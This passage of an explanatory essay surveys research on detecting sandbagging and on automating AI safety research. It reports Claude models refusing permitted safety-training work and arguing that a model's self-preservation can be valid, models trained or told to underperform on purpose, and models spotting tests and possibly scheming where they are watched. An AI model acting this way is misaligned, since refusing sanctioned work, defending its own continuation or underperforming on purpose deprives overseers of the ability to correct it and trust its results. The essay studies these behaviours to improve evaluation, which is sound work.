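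Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, ran something close to this test. They put four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them tasks such as generating training data or summarizing experiments. In some versions, the purpose was to change a model's safety-related behaviour, such as making it less inclined to preserve itself, and in others it was ordinary, such as improving a model's maths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety work far more often than the ordinary work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less.

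An automated grader flagged a few cases as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. The two Claude models refused openly and gave reasons, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that an AI shouldn't help to train itself without proper human oversight. Their overseers therefore knew what was missing, unlike the team that receives plan B. The change of purpose also changed the task itself, since making a model less inclined to protect itself is a different project from making it better at maths.

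Refusals like these could come from caution learned in training rather than from a hidden aim. The test itself can also create a difference. Souly and colleagues had another AI model play the user and instructed it to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned harmless tasks into objectionable ones. For example, it changed a task about improving maths into one about teaching models to solve students' homework for them.

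A new label may also change a model's score because the new wording suits the model better or worse. Taylor and colleagues found that apparently unrelated prompts could raise the scores of honest models, and that different models responded to different prompts. A relabelling test therefore needs a baseline. If harmless changes of wording often move a model's score by five points, a five-point drop under the safety label is weak evidence that the model is holding back.

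### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that doesn't depend on wording. They added random numbers to a model's weights, reasoning that this should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, but that in a sandbagging model it might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability.

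They told models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, then gradually increased the noise, repeating this with five sets of random numbers. They compared each model's best score at any noise level with its score without noise:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

In their main experiments, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.07 for models that were trying and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to fail. A simple classifier based on the ratio was also right about a larger model under both kinds of instruction, and about a password-locked model.

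Very large ratios are less impressive than they look. A model whose score rises 10.3-fold must have started below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing among four options gets 25%, so noise that only turned the model's deliberate errors into guesses would have more than doubled its score. The ratio is also biased upwards for honest models, because it uses the best of several hundred scores, some of which will be high by luck.

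Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the test after their contest. Again, models told to sandbag roughly doubled their scores. The two models that the red team had trained to sandbag improved much less. Their average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, and far too small to identify a sandbagger with confidence. The sandbaggers' scores often rose with noise even after they had received the password. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the test cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure to get the best out of a model.

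*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that the test also requires access to the weights. An outside auditor who can only send prompts therefore cannot use it.

Fine-tuning was a better test for sandbagging than noise. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task removed the sandbagging on that task in both trained models. But it also raised an honest model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The size of the improvement doesn't show how much a model was hiding, either. One sandbagger gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges after the demonstration, although the password had raised its score by only 13. The blue team had not had time to try this training on the hacking challenges. Even when it was allowed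 to train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly.

These comparisons all depend on scores that reflect the missing quality. Suppose the model writes its best plan for a capabilities project and an adequate one for the same project relabelled as safety research. The team, unable to see the difference, would score both at 0.7 and conclude that the label had no effect. Tests that use noise or fine-tuning have the same limitation, so the team can use any of these tests only where it has an objective result or a borrowed judge.

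### From the test to the real task

The team must then assume that what it learned on those tasks also holds for its real work. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work developers want done, from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Practising on the proxy might teach a model what drives honest behaviour. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the model might only learn to predict their results.

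To confirm that skill at the proxy carries over to the true task, someone has to evaluate performance on the true task, which the team could not do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict when skill will carry over. The other is to improve people's ability to judge the true task, for example with debate or decomposition. If the improved method took too many resources for everyday training, developers could train on the proxy and use the improved method for occasional checks.

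Research projects with known answers are a biased sample of research questions, because they include only questions that somebody found a way to settle. A team that did well on a hundred such projects would have good evidence that it would do well on the next one of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it could judge an overall strategy for making advanced AI safe.

A model may also behave differently once it is in use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this than about whether the proxy tracks the true task, because developers can keep training a model on the work it does after release. But they set aside models that scheme. On any task with a borrowed judge, someone knows the answer, and a scheming model has the most reason to try hard where it suspects this.

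Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In the simulated research jobs, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures count only suspicions the models stated. Souly and colleagues also asked models to distinguish transcripts of their simulations from records of real use. The models did little better than chance when both showed ordinary coding tasks, but much better when the simulation offered a chance to sabotage research, often citing how sensitive the situation was. More realistic software cannot fully solve this problem, because the task itself can reveal that it is a test.

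### Starting where experiments can answer

Carlsmith would respond to these difficulties by first automating the safety research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. People have a good record of judging such work, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed. People's record on conceptual research is much weaker, and experts in fields such as philosophy still disagree about many of the main questions. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that do all kinds of safety research as well as top human experts without first making major conceptual advances.

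Once AI systems can do empirical safety research well, developers could use them to improve the evaluation of everything else. The systems could run many more tests of the kind described above, including tests that people had not thought of. They could also study how training generalizes from easy to hard work. For example, if people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and check whether it improves at level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would improve its work at level 3. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work on models that scheme.

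Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about the starting point, because even work that looks easy to check involves many judgement calls. When an agent searches another model for bad behaviour, it has to decide what to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what it sees. People must then decide what the results imply for a more capable system in real use. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that much of the difficulty of conceptual research is already present in empirical safety research.

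The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues partly supports both sides. The questions were empirical, and the experts easily recognized that the answers were bad, which fits Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate this kind of work. But the agents failed mainly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. Those are matters of judgement, and an agent that can run hundreds of experiments may still be bad at them.

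Carlsmith also suggests ways to test the evaluation of conceptual work directly. Philosophers who disagree about the big questions often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people catch them. They could also build a simple simulated society, ask an AI system to forecast what will happen in it, and run the simulation to check the forecast. These tests would have known answers but would still be proxies for judging a safety strategy, so researchers would have to show that success on them carries over to that task.
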